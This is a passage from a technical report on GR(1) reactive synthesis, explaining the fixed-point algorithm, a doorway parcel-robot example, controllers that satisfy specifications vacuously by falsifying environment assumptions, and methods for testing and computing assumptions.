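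Any controller that meets the strict requirements also satisfies the plain implication, but a second example from the same paper shows that the converse is false. The environment must always keep x true and must make x equal to y infinitely often. The controller must always keep y equal to x and must make y false infinitely often. Under the plain reading, a controller can satisfy the implication by always setting y to the opposite of x, which breaks its own safety rule but also makes the environment's liveness assumption false. The strict reading rules this out, so the designer learns that the specification has no acceptable solution. However, a controller can sometimes falsify a liveness assumption without breaking its safety rules, and the strict reading still allows that. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, say synthesis tools often produce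 such controllers.

### Three nested fixed points

The algorithm finds the states from which the controller can win. Its basic operation computes Pre(W), the set of states where, for every legal input, the controller has a legal reply that puts the next state in W.

The algorithm applies this operation repeatedly until the set it is computing stops changing. Such a set is a fixed point. A least fixed point, written μ, starts with no states and grows, which suits conditions such as "the controller can get there in finitely many steps". A greatest fixed point, written ν, starts with all states and shrinks, which suits conditions such as "the controller can keep this up forever". The winning states for goal gⱼ are

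Zⱼ = νZⱼ. μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

where the first goal follows the last, and the algorithm computes all the Zⱼ together. As *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains, the three terms in the bracket describe three kinds of state:

- gⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁): the current goal holds, and the controller can go on to pursue the next one.
- Pre(Y): the controller can get closer to the current goal.
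- ¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X): one of the assumed conditions is false at the moment, and the controller can wait, possibly forever.

The controller may wait forever in the third case because aᵢ would then hold only finitely often, making the liveness assumption false. The innermost fixed point, over X, finds the states where the controller can wait like this. The middle one, over Y, ensures that the controller needs only finitely many steps of progress to reach the goal. The outermost, over the Zⱼ, ensures that after reaching each goal the controller can always start on the next. The specification is realizable if, for every permitted initial input, the controller can choose an initial output that puts the game in a winning state.

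With n goals, m liveness assumptions and N states, this takes on the order of n·m·N² computations of Pre. A naive implementation needs N³ because it starts each fixed point from scratch instead of from earlier approximations. N is exponential in the number of variables, so the method is singly exponential, whereas full LTL synthesis is doubly exponential.

To extract a controller, the algorithm saves the intermediate sets. A state's rank for a goal is the round in which the state first enters Y. The controller uses the ranks, the sets X and a counter for the current goal. If the current goal holds, the controller moves to any winning state and advances the counter. Otherwise, it moves to a state of lower rank if it can. If it can't, some aᵢ is false, and it stays within the corresponding set X.

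### The doorway controller

In the parcel example, the rules allow five states. The robot can be in A or B with the door open or closed, or in the doorway with the door open. For the goal inB, the set Y grows in three rounds.

1. Both states with the robot in B enter, because the goal already holds there.
2. The doorway enters, because Assumption 1 keeps the door open for the next step and the robot can move into B. Room A with the door closed also enters, through the third term. If the door stays closed forever, Assumption 2 is false, and if it opens, the robot steps into the doorway.
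3. Room A with the door open enters. At the next step the door is either still open, so the robot steps into the doorway, or closed, so the robot waits in A.

All five states are now in the set. The example is symmetric, so the same is true for the goal inA. The outermost fixed point removes nothing, and the specification is realizable. The extracted controller could then run like this:

| Step | Door | Robot | Current goal | What happens |
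|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | A | inA | the goal already holds |
| 1 | closed | A | inB | the counter advances and the robot waits |
| 2 | open | doorway | inB | the robot enters as soon as the door opens |
| 3 | open | B | inB | Assumption 1 keeps the door open |
| 4 | closed | B | inA | the counter advances and the robot waits |
| 5 | open | doorway | inA | the robot starts back |
| 6 | open | A | inA | the robot arrives |

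At step 2 the controller has to enter the doorway. If it stayed in A with the door open, its rank would rise from 2 to 3, and it could stay there forever. The first rule is looser because it allows any move to a winning state, so a tool could return a controller that waits in B for a step after each delivery, even with the door open.

If the designer deletes Assumption 1, the door can trap the robot in the doorway with no legal move. The doorway then never enters Y, and the set for inB contains only room B. On the next pass of the outermost fixed point, being in A no longer counts as progress, because the robot can't go on to B. The winning set becomes empty, and the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) describes a similar problem for a vacuum-cleaning robot, where doors can open while the robot is far away and close when it tries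 to pass.

### How well it scales

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on hardware by specifying an arbiter for a bus designed by the chip company ARM. The arbiter decides which of several devices ("masters") may use shared wiring. One of their assumptions is that the signal that a transfer has finished must be on infinitely often, since otherwise the bus locks up. This assumption has the same form as Assumption 2. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters.

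Computing the winning states took only a small fraction of that time, and most of the rest went into constructing the strategy. A designer can therefore find out fairly quickly whether a set of assumptions is strong enough, even when building the controller is slow. The specification was also short enough for outsiders to check, and ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version. Synthesis couldn't have corrected those errors, because it takes the specification as given.

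### From a floor plan to a moving robot

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) connects the discrete steps of the game to a robot's continuous motion through space. Its method turns a map, a robot model and a GR(1) specification into a controller for the robot, and each stage adds its own assumptions.

The designer first divides the floor into convex polygons. Each region i gets a proposition rᵢ, which is true when the robot is in that region. This stage assumes that the map is complete and correct and that the robot knows where it is. A program can generate the formulas that describe which regions are adjacent.

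Next, each sensor and each action, such as turning on a camera, becomes a yes-or-no proposition. For a complex sensor such as a vision system, the proposition might be "the camera sees a dog". Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that sensors are perfect, meaning that a proposition is true exactly when the corresponding fact is. This assumption doesn't appear in the formula. The formula's assumptions restrict how sensor values may behave, but a shadow that the vision system mistakes for a dog produces the same value as a real dog.

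The synthesis algorithm then produces an automaton whose transitions determine which region the robot enters next. For each transition, a motion controller must drive the robot from anywhere in the current region into the next one without crossing a third. In the paper, this controller maps the polygon to a disk, solves Laplace's equation there to get a potential function, and maps the solution back to steer the robot towards the edge shared with the next region. The method assumes a robot that can move in any direction at a velocity the controller sets directly. For a robot that steers like a car, the designer needs other motion controllers with the same property, and the overall guarantee holds only if such controllers exist.

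During execution, the robot repeatedly reads its sensors, picks the next state of the automaton and runs the matching motion controller. In an earlier version, the robot read its sensors only when it entered a new region. The newer version lets it change direction midway, although an action such as turning on the camera may still have to wait until the robot enters a region. A single step of the game can therefore take several seconds on a real floor. For the parcel robot, Assumption 1 would mean that the door stays open until the robot has driven through, so a fixed timer on the door might not be enough.

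Their main example takes place in a workspace of 12 regions. The robot searches regions 1, 3, 5 and 8 for a character called Nemo. When it finds him, it must stay where it is and turn on its camera, and if he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. The specification has one input, sNemo, and 13 outputs, for the 12 regions and the camera. The designer assumes that the robot doesn't see Nemo at the start and that sNemo can't change while the robot is outside the four search regions:

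G((¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬r₈) → (X sNemo ↔ sNemo))

The specification has no liveness assumption, so the guarantee holds even if Nemo never appears. Each search region has a goal of the form G F (r₁ ∨ sNemo), which the robot can meet by either visiting the region or seeing Nemo infinitely often. The automaton has no transition for sensing Nemo in region 9.

In a larger example with 35 regions, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places by showing a bone, trailing yarn or playing a flute. The first version of its ten rules was contradictory. One rule required the robot to start herding a cat whenever it saw one, unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to start herding a dog when it saw one, and a third forbade herding both at once. If a dog and a cat appeared together, the robot had no legal move. The tool therefore produced no automaton, and Kress-Gazit and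 colleagues added an exception for dogs.

With several robots, each one can treat the others as part of its environment, as long as they don't need exact timing, such as entering a room at the same moment. In a two-robot version of the Nemo task, the first robot searches for Nemo and sends a message when it finds him, and the second joins it and turns on a light. The second robot's specification has four inputs, one per possible message, and assumes that at most one of them is true at a time. The first robot's messages satisfy that assumption because it is in only one region at a time. The second robot's automaton has 55 states.

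On a desktop computer of the time, the program generated automata with a few hundred states in seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour. Robot designers still use GR(1). For example, *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) synthesizes robot supervisors with slugs, a tool that applies the strict reading of the safety parts.

### Fair planning as a synthesis problem

Synthesis can also solve the planning problems from the start of this report. D'Ippolito and colleagues precisely defined the fairness assumption behind strong-cyclic plans and used their definition to translate those problems into games. The direct translation treats the planning model's facts as inputs and the actions as outputs. The controller must reach the goal whenever outcomes follow the model and are fair in each state.

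The direct translation is correct but impractical, because the formula is outside the known efficient fragments and general LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time. The length of the state-by-state fairness assumption also grows exponentially with the number of facts. Planning of this kind needs only singly exponential time, so solving it through the direct translation takes longer than necessary.

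D'Ippolito and colleagues therefore built fairness into the rules of the game. Each action takes three moves:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The environment decides which of the two players will choose the outcome.
3. That player chooses one of the outcomes in the model.

The agent wins if the run is in a goal state infinitely often or if the environment chooses outcomes infinitely often. (Once the agent reaches the goal, it can stay there.) The environment can therefore win only if it eventually stops choosing outcomes and leaves them all to the agent.

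In the coconut example, the environment can choose "stays whole" a thousand times, but it loses if it does so forever. Once it leaves the choice to the agent, the agent chooses "broken" and reaches the goal. Under the same rule, the environment loses if it coordinates the two coins from the first section forever, since it has to choose outcomes infinitely often to do so. But if the model includes a door that can close on the robot and trap it, the environment needs to choose only once to win. It closes the door and then leaves every later outcome to the agent, which can no longer reach the goal.

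D'Ippolito and colleagues proved that the agent has a winning strategy in this game exactly when the planning problem has a strong-cyclic plan, and that one can read the plan off the strategy. With p facts and k actions, the game has on the order of 4·2ᵖ·k states, and solving it takes time quadratic in that number. The running time is singly exponential, so the translation no longer makes the planning problem harder.

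The winning condition is a single formula, G F φ, so the game is a special case of GR(1) with one goal and no liveness assumptions. The fairness assumption is now part of the rule about who chooses outcomes instead of a formula in the specification, so a designer who wants to drop it for one action, such as buying a lottery ticket, has to change the game for that action.

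## Controllers that succeed by making their assumptions false

The specifications in the previous section all have the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds". Such a statement is true, or "vacuously true" in logicians' terms, whenever its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy it without providing the guarantee by making an assumption fail. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a controller to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player near the end of the match.

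### A robot that parks on the mat

Suppose there is a mat in the corner of room A where the door swings, and a sensor keeps the door shut while anything stands on the mat. The robot can step from the rest of room A onto the mat and back, whatever the door is doing. Assumptions 1 and 2 from the doorway example still apply: the door is open at the next step whenever the robot is in the doorway, and it is open infinitely often. The designer adds Assumption 3, under which the door is shut at the next step whenever the robot is on the mat:

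G(onMat → X ¬open)

The guarantee is unchanged. A robot that waits beside the mat can deliver parcels as it did without the mat. But a robot that drives onto the mat and stays there also satisfies the specification, even though room B never gets a parcel. By Assumption 3, the door never opens again, which makes Assumption 2 false and the formula true.

The strict reading of GR(1) allows this controller because the parked robot breaks none of its own safety rules. Bloem and colleagues use a server that grants requests to show what the strict reading does and doesn't exclude. The designer assumes that requests arrive infinitely often, and that after each request no other arrives until the server has granted it. If the server must grant each request at the next step, never granting anything breaks a safety rule, so the strict reading excludes a server that does this. If the server only has to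 grant each request eventually, it can withhold a grant forever without breaking a safety rule. The client then can't send another request, so the first assumption fails.

The mat can also hide a missing assumption. In the original example, if a designer left out Assumption 1, the tool reported that the specification was unrealizable. With the mat in the model, the tool reports that the specification is realizable and returns a controller that parks. The designer gets no warning that no controller can guarantee deliveries without Assumption 1.

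### Why synthesis tools return such controllers

The problem arises because the GR(1) algorithm lets the controller wait in some states for an assumed condition. For the goal inB, these states include room A with the door closed and the mat with the door closed, both of rank 2. While the door stays closed, a robot in room A can't reach a state of lower rank, so it only has to remain in waiting states, and it may do so by moving to the mat. The two states have the same rank even though the door may still open while the robot is in room A, but the robot holds it shut while on the mat.

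Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, trace the problem to this step and to another that involves safety assumptions. Suppose the mat extends into the doorway. Once the robot is there, Assumption 1 requires the door to be open at the next step and Assumption 3 requires it to be shut. The door has no legal move, so it loses the game. The algorithm adds such states to the winning set in its first round, and the extracted controller may then steer the robot toward them instead of making real progress. Whether a real door is then open or shut, it violates one of the assumptions, so the proof no longer applies.

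In their own example, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15 × 8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which could be a person. The designer assumes that if the two are next to each other for a long time, the obstacle eventually moves away. When the obstacle stands in a corner, the synthesized robot heads for its goal only if the goal is already very close. Otherwise, it may drive to the obstacle and trap it in the corner, so that it can't move away as assumed.

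Majumdar and colleagues got a similar result from the synthesis tool slugs in a maze of three columns and two rows, where the only way between the rows is through the middle column. The first robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. The designer assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells, so it can't block the middle forever. The two robots could take turns, but in the controller that slugs produced, the first robot waits until the second has gone to the upper row, then drives into the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the second robot hesitates at the start, the first parks in the middle column instead. In both cases the second robot can't keep visiting both of its cells, which makes the assumption false.

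### Testing the assumptions before synthesis

One response is to blame the parked robot on badly written assumptions. Klein and Pnueli examined the problem for GR(1) in 2010, and later work calls assumptions without this defect well-separated. The user guide to Spectra, from Tel Aviv University, defines assumptions as well-separated if no system can force the environment to violate them from any reachable state.

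*Realizability Is Not Enough* describes how a tool can test for this by solving another GR(1) game. The new game keeps the assumptions, deletes all of the robot's safety rules, and replaces the robot's goals with the impossible goal "false". The robot can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can win from some state that the environment can reach, as it does in the mat example by parking, the specification isn't well-separated.

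Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran such a test on 79 specifications and found that the defect was common. Their tools also compute a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. The Spectra guide has an example with a cargo robot and five assumptions. One is that the robot is at a station infinitely often, and another is that it doesn't arrive at or leave a station while its motor is off. These two form a core, because the robot can stop its motor between stations and stay there. The other three, about lifting and dropping cargo, are not part of the core. In the parcel example, the core consists of Assumptions 2 and 3.

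The designer then has to change the specification, and here weakening Assumption 2 to G F (open ∨ onMat) is enough. If the robot parks on the mat, the new assumption remains true, so the robot must still make its deliveries and parking no longer satisfies the specification. If the robot stays off the mat, the new assumption is as strong as the old one, and the original controller still works.

Ehlers and his co-authors consider almost the same repair, for a door that can't open while the robot stands just inside it, and agree that it works. They object that a larger specification may contain many such cases, which can be hard to find. Writing an exception for each would defeat the purpose of synthesis, which is to let the designer describe the task and leave the details to a program. Cores help with the search, but the designer still has to think of each exception.

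The test can also reject harmless specifications. If the designer forbids the robot to step on the mat, no controller can exploit it, but the specification still fails because the test ignores the robot's rules.

The first section's test, that the environment can make the assumptions true whatever the agent does, is a related requirement. Aminof and colleagues, who impose it, treat an assumption as a description of the environment strategies the agent might face, and the agent has to succeed against all of them. In the parcel example, a strategy is a complete rule for how the door behaves. No such rule makes all three assumptions true if the robot parks on the mat, so the assumptions describe no strategies at all. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, argue that this view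 is better than the usual one, which treats assumptions as sets of runs. You can tell from a set of runs that the door never opened, but not whether the door or the robot was responsible.

If the environment does have such a strategy, a correct controller can't rely on vacuous success alone. Against that strategy the assumptions stay true, so the controller has to meet the guarantee. But this only ensures that the environment can comply if it plays correctly from the start. Suppose the mat holds the door shut only when it is already shut:

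G((onMat ∧ ¬open) → X ¬open)

A door that is always open satisfies this version of Assumption 3 and the other two whatever the robot does, so the assumptions pass the weaker check. But a real door sometimes closes, and the robot can then park on the mat and keep it closed permanently. Well-separation is stronger because it covers every reachable state, including those where the door is closed, so these assumptions fail it.

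### Controllers that leave the environment a way to comply

Another response is to keep the assumptions and restrict which controllers are acceptable. Majumdar and his co-authors require a controller to be non-conflicting, meaning that at every point in every run, the environment can still continue in some way that meets all its liveness assumptions. A robot can wait beside the mat under this condition but cannot park on it. In the maze, their algorithm produces the controller in which the robots take turns. It would also restore the lost warning about Assumption 1. Without that assumption, the tool would report that there is no solution, because no controller can both leave the door free to open and guarantee deliveries.

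A designer can't get the same effect by adding another LTL formula to the specification, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Suppose the robot waits in room A and the door never opens. This run is harmless if the controller would have made deliveries once the door opened, but it already conflicts with the assumptions if the controller would have responded to the open door by parking on the mat forever. The formula has the same truth value in both cases, so it can't separate the two controllers.

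The synthesis algorithm therefore has to change. Majumdar and his co-authors use four nested fixed points instead of the three in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

Ehlers and colleagues had earlier imposed nearly the same condition under the name "cooperative", and included safety assumptions in it. Their method changes the standard algorithm in three ways:

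1. It deletes every robot move that would leave the environment without a legal move. In the example with the long mat, the robot may no longer enter the doorway.
2. It keeps a waiting state only if some path leads from it to the current goal or to a state of lower rank. The extracted controller follows the shortest such path where the environment permits. A robot on the mat therefore steps off, because the door can't open until it does.
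3. It requires that every winning state have a path to each condition the environment is supposed to meet infinitely often. The controller then cycles through these conditions as well as its own goals, and gives the environment a chance to meet each one.

The third change matters when an assumption plays no part in the robot's task. Without this change, the robot could finish its own work and still block someone else's.

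Both methods have the same theoretical complexity, but the cooperative one was slower in the reported measurements. On the 15 × 8 grid, synthesis took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.8. On a 32 × 32 maze with a door and about two million positions, it took 464 seconds instead of 28, about 17 times as long, and used nearly three times as much memory.

Cooperative synthesis can also fail where ordinary synthesis succeeds. If the environment can move itself into a dead end, no cooperative controller exists, because a run that reaches the dead end can't continue. Ehlers and his co-authors suggest also computing an ordinary controller and switching to the cooperative one whenever the game reaches a state that allows it. They add that a specification with such dead ends is probably flawed.

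Both definitions require only that compliance remain possible, which is a fairly weak requirement. For example, a robot could stand on the mat for 59 of every 60 steps and deliver a parcel if the door opens in the remaining step. This controller is non-conflicting because, at every point, the door could still open infinitely often. But the door will never open if its attempts always occur while the robot is on the mat. The preference for short paths in Ehlers and colleagues' method makes such a controller less likely, but the definition permits it.

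More recent tools combine the two responses. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) offers faster ways to detect specifications that aren't well-separated, and a method for synthesizing controllers that don't exploit them. The robot software in *Realizability Is Not Enough* reports a failed well-separation test as a diagnosis and continues. After synthesis, a separate program searches the finished controller for states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal, and blocks the controller if it finds any. This search would catch the parked robot. In tests with fairness assumptions about actions that the robot retries, some realizable specifications yielded controllers that could enter cycles from which the goal was unreachable. The search examines one particular controller, though, and passing it doesn't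 prove that the controller is non-conflicting.

### Where the remedies disagree

In their 2014 paper, Bloem and his co-authors list four aims for a synthesized controller. It should be correct, meaning that it meets the guarantee whenever the assumptions hold. It shouldn't be lazy, so it should still do as well as it can when the assumptions fail. It should never give up when only a hostile environment could defeat it. And it should cooperate, by allowing or helping the environment to meet the assumptions. The plain formula "assumptions imply guarantee" secures only the first aim, and none of the methods they surveyed achieved all four.

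They also score the possible outcomes. Only the order within each column matters:

| Assumptions | Guarantee | Standard synthesis | Cooperative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | met | 1 | 1 |
| fail | met | 1 | 0.75 |
| hold | not met | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | not met | 1 | 0 |

The robot on the mat belongs in the last row. Standard synthesis gives it the same score as a robot that delivers every parcel, while the cooperative view ranks it below a robot that does nothing and leaves the door alone. The cooperative ranking suits systems built by several teams, where one team's assumption about a component is another team's specification for it. In such a system, a component that forces its neighbour to fail damages the whole system, even if it still satisfies its own contract.

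If the same designer builds both components, another option is assume-guarantee synthesis, which Bloem and his co-authors attribute to Chatterjee and Henzinger. It constructs the two together, so that each still works if someone replaces the other with a component that meets the same specification as the original. This could work for the two robots in the maze, but not for a door or a person whose behaviour the designer doesn't control.

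The remedies also differ when the guarantee itself requires the robot to break an assumption. Suppose the building has a fire alarm. Once it sounds, the robot must stand on the mat permanently to keep the door shut, and it no longer has to make deliveries. A robot that obeys makes Assumption 2 false, but this time the designer wants it to. Non-conflicting synthesis finds no solution, because the alarm may sound and the door can't open afterwards. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015), which handles full LTL in doubly exponential time, puts the guarantee ahead of the assumptions and would let the robot hold the door. A 2013 definition that Bloem and his co-authors describe would also let it do so. Under that definition, a controller may force an assumption to fail only if no other controller that achieves the guarantee could have avoided it. A designer who uses non-conflicting synthesis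 has to write the exception into Assumption 2, so that the door needs to open infinitely often only if the alarm never sounds.

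## Computing the assumptions a task needs

In the synthesis examples so far, the designer wrote every assumption by hand. If the designer forgets one, the tool usually reports that the specification is unrealizable, and someone has to work out what is missing. This can take a long time, because an unrealizable specification has no controller to run or simulate. Several programs now propose the missing assumptions. A proposed assumption that passes their tests makes the specification realizable, but it may still be false of the real door.

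### From a counterstrategy to an assumption

Most of these programs start from a counterstrategy. In GR(1) synthesis, this is a finite-state machine that reads the robot's moves and sets the inputs. On every run, the stated assumptions hold and at least one guarantee fails. If the designer deletes Assumption 2 from the doorway example, a machine with a single state is enough. It keeps the door closed whatever the robot does, so no parcel reaches room B.

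A new assumption can rescue the specification only if it rules out this counterstrategy. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, find candidates by working backwards. Their program searches the machine for simple statements that are true on all its runs, and negates them. The closed door gives three:

| True on every run | Proposed assumption | Meaning |
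|---|---|---|
| F G ¬open | G F open | The door is open infinitely often. |
| F ¬open | G open | The door is always open. |
| F(¬open ∧ X ¬open) | G(¬open → X open) | The door is never closed for two steps in a row. |

Any of the three assumptions makes the specification realizable again. The first is Assumption 2, that the door is open infinitely often. The other two are stronger, because each implies the first but is not implied by it. The first is the safest to accept because it holds in every building where either of the others does.

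If a candidate isn't enough, the program computes a new counterstrategy for the strengthened specification and searches again. The user chooses which variables the candidates may mention, and this choice matters if the designer deletes Assumption 1 instead. The counterstrategy is then the one from the first section, where the door closes once the robot has spent a step in the doorway. If candidates may mention only the variable *open*, the program could propose that the door be closed infinitely often. This rules out the counterstrategy, under which the door stays open forever if the robot never enters. But a door that opens and closes while the robot waits can still trap it later. Assumption 1 mentions the robot's location, so only an extended version of the program, which lets candidates mention the controller's outputs, can find it.

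An earlier program by Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) required more work from its users, who had to write templates, which are formulas with blanks for the variables. The program then tried every way of filling in the blanks.

Alur and colleagues tested their method on the bus arbiter from the section on synthesis, after deleting the assumption that the "transfer finished" signal is on infinitely often. The program recovered this assumption from one counterstrategy with five states. It also found other assumptions that restored realizability. One of them was that a device never requests the bus from the second step onwards, so an arbiter built on it could ignore that device.

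### Interpolation

*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) removes the need for the user to choose variables. The method builds one formula from the assumptions and a single run of the counterstrategy, and a second, which contradicts the first, from the guarantees. It then computes a Craig interpolant, a third formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables the two share. The interpolant serves as a short explanation of the contradiction.

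One of their examples is a lift that must visit three floors infinitely often but may move only when someone is pressing a button. The environment wins if nobody ever presses one. The interpolant says that nobody is pressing a button in the first two states of the run, and the program turns its negation into three candidates:

- Someone is pressing a button at the start.
- Whenever nobody is pressing a button, someone is at the next step.
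- Someone presses a button infinitely often.

All three restore realizability, but the first does so only because it contradicts the existing assumption that nobody is pressing a button at the start. No environment can satisfy both assumptions, so the specification becomes vacuously true.

Excluding one run is enough to rule out a counterstrategy, so this method can produce weaker assumptions than the previous one, which excludes all of the machine's runs. However, Cavezza and Alrajeh acknowledge that it may produce assumptions that mention only the controller's outputs, which are hard to interpret as limits on the environment. In the parcel example, one such assumption would be "the robot is in room B infinitely often". The robot could make this false by staying in room A, so the assumption would also fail the well-separation test.

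### How many answers there are

A search that keeps adding assumptions can end up with more than it needs, because a later one may make an earlier one redundant. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, remove an assumption whenever the rest still rule out every counterstrategy found so far. They ran the search for 24 hours on each of six specifications, and compared it with earlier results from a search without this step. Four of the comparisons were:

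| Specification | Ordinary search | Search that removes redundant assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter, 2 masters | 84 answers, most often with 4 assumptions | 59 answers, most often with 2 |
| Bus arbiter, 8 masters | 10 answers, all with 4 assumptions | no answers |
| Lego-sorting robot | 28 answers, most often with 5 assumptions | 22 answers, all with 1 |
| Self-balancing robot | 896 answers, most often with 3 assumptions | 483 answers, most often with 2 |

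Some of these answers may be the same condition written differently, because answers were counted as distinct whenever their text differed. A designer who asks what is missing may still get hundreds of answers. Short answers are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily weak. "The door is always open" is a single assumption, yet it rules out far more than Assumption 2 does.

### Why there may be no weakest assumption

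One assumption is weaker than another if it allows every run that the other allows and some more. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) showed in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that some unrealizable specifications have no single weakest assumption that makes them realizable. The parcel robot's specification is one of these if the designer deletes Assumption 1.

Suppose the door keeps opening and closing on a timer, and stays open for at least two steps each time. The robot can wait for the door to open, enter at once, and reach the other room before the door closes. This timer assumption makes the specification realizable without Assumption 1. Neither assumption is weaker than the other, since only Assumption 1 allows the door to stay open forever, and only the timer assumption allows it to close on a robot that enters late.

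Now suppose the designer assumes only that the door is of one kind or the other. The door is open when the robot starts and has stayed open so far. If the robot waits for the door to close and open again, it may wait forever. If the robot enters, the door may close on it. No controller can guarantee deliveries under this combined assumption. A single weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either assumption allows, so it can't exist.

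Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that a weaker assumption may restrict the controller instead of the environment. For example, the designer could weaken Assumption 1 so that it stops applying once the robot has lingered in a room with the door open. A robot that always leaves promptly still succeeds, but the designer can no longer use a controller that lingers.

### Minimal assumptions on the game graph

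The method in the same paper restricts moves in the game between the controller and the environment. Its two steps together can recover both doorway assumptions if the designer deletes them.

The program first finds every state from which the robot and the door could still meet the guarantee if they cooperated, and forbids every door move that leads out of this set. In the doorway example, the only such move is closing the door while the robot is in the doorway, so forbidding it gives Assumption 1. This step takes polynomial time and produces the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that is sufficient for the safety part of the specification. It allows every move after which that part could still hold.

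In the second step, the program adds liveness by requiring some of the remaining door moves to be fair, in the state-by-state sense from the first section. For the parcel robot, two such moves are enough: the door opening while the robot waits at it in A, and the door opening while the robot waits at it in B. Because a closed door keeps the robot where it is, these two conditions amount to Assumption 2.

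Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in all cases. The proof translates 3SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses, into a game. In the game, each variable has one environment move for "true" and one for "false", and if there are n variables, the program may make at most n moves fair. Choosing the fair moves is then as hard as solving 3SAT.

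Chatterjee and colleagues therefore settle for a locally minimal set. Their program starts by assuming that every environment move is fair, then drops these assumptions one at a time as long as the controller can still win. Every assumption left at the end is necessary, although a different set might have been smaller. For simple goals, such as visiting certain states infinitely often, each check takes polynomial time because the program can treat the fair moves as random.

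The computed assumption can be hard to read. In one of their examples, a system must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal. The program returned an automaton that they couldn't express as an LTL formula.

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) looks for weakest assumptions and also considers two narrower classes. Ensurable assumptions are ones the controller cannot make false, and input assumptions don't depend on the controller's outputs. The timer assumption is an input assumption, but Assumption 1 isn't, because it depends on where the robot is.

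### Permissive assumptions

Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, require an assumption to be permissive instead of seeking the smallest set of restrictions. A permissive assumption holds on every run that meets the guarantee, so it excludes only runs on which the controller fails anyway.

Assumptions 1 and 2 are both permissive. If the robot keeps visiting both rooms, the door must be open infinitely often, and if the robot is never in the doorway with the door closed, the door must be open after each step the robot spends there. The timer assumption isn't permissive, because it excludes a door that is always open, even though the robot could deliver parcels through it. Permissiveness matters most when a second team still has to build the door to meet the robot's assumption, because an assumption that isn't permissive could rule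 out designs that would have worked.

Anand and colleagues get permissive assumptions by applying fairness to groups of moves. Suppose there are two doors between the rooms. If fairness applies only to single moves, the assumption has to specify which door keeps opening, which excludes runs where the robot always uses the other one. A "live group" requires only that at least one of the two doors keeps opening.

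Their algorithm takes time on the order of n⁴ for a game with n states. They compared their tool, SIMPA, with their own reimplementation of an older tool, GIST, on 230 games from a synthesis competition. SIMPA took 65 seconds on average and always finished within the one-hour limit. GIST averaged 1,079 seconds and exceeded the limit on 59 games. On a small arbiter with two clients, SIMPA's assumptions were also less strict than the handwritten ones in the literature. In one situation, the handwritten assumptions required a client to make a particular move next, while SIMPA's required that move only eventually.

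### Recent tools

*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two more algorithms that propose assumptions. One works from a condensed form of the counterstrategy and can suggest many different repairs, but it may fail to find a repair for some specifications that have one. The other works directly from the specification.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models, with a model checker to verify their answers, outperform dedicated synthesis tools. When a specification is unrealizable, the model checker can verify a counterstrategy by confirming, one assumption at a time, that each holds while the guarantees fail. The mining methods above could then use the verified counterstrategy as input. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after an assumption has failed during execution.

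### What to check before accepting an assumption

Apart from hints such as templates or a choice of variables, these methods use only the specification, so they find assumptions that are sufficient for the proof but may be false in the actual building. Suppose the building has a timer door with no sensor. A program that looks for permissive assumptions would return Assumption 1, which is false there, and a robot that relied on it could enter just before the door closed. The timer assumption is less permissive, but it is true in this building, and a controller built on it would work. The specification is the same for both buildings, so someone has to inspect the door to find out whether Assumption 1 is true.

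A tool can check that a new assumption doesn't contradict the old ones and, with the well-separation test, that the controller can't force the assumption to fail, but a person has to check whether it excludes something the system is supposed to handle. In the example with the cancel signal, "nobody ever cancels" is a sufficient assumption, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. This mistake is easy to miss because the tool still reports success and returns a controller.

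If an assumption is false but useful, the designer may be able to make it true, for example by having a sensor fitted to the door. The designer may also have reason to accept a stronger assumption than the proof needs. "The door never stays closed for more than ten minutes" rules out more than Assumption 2 does, but if the building's staff can vouch for it, it limits how long the robot has to wait, and a monitor can detect when it fails.

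## Detecting a broken assumption during execution

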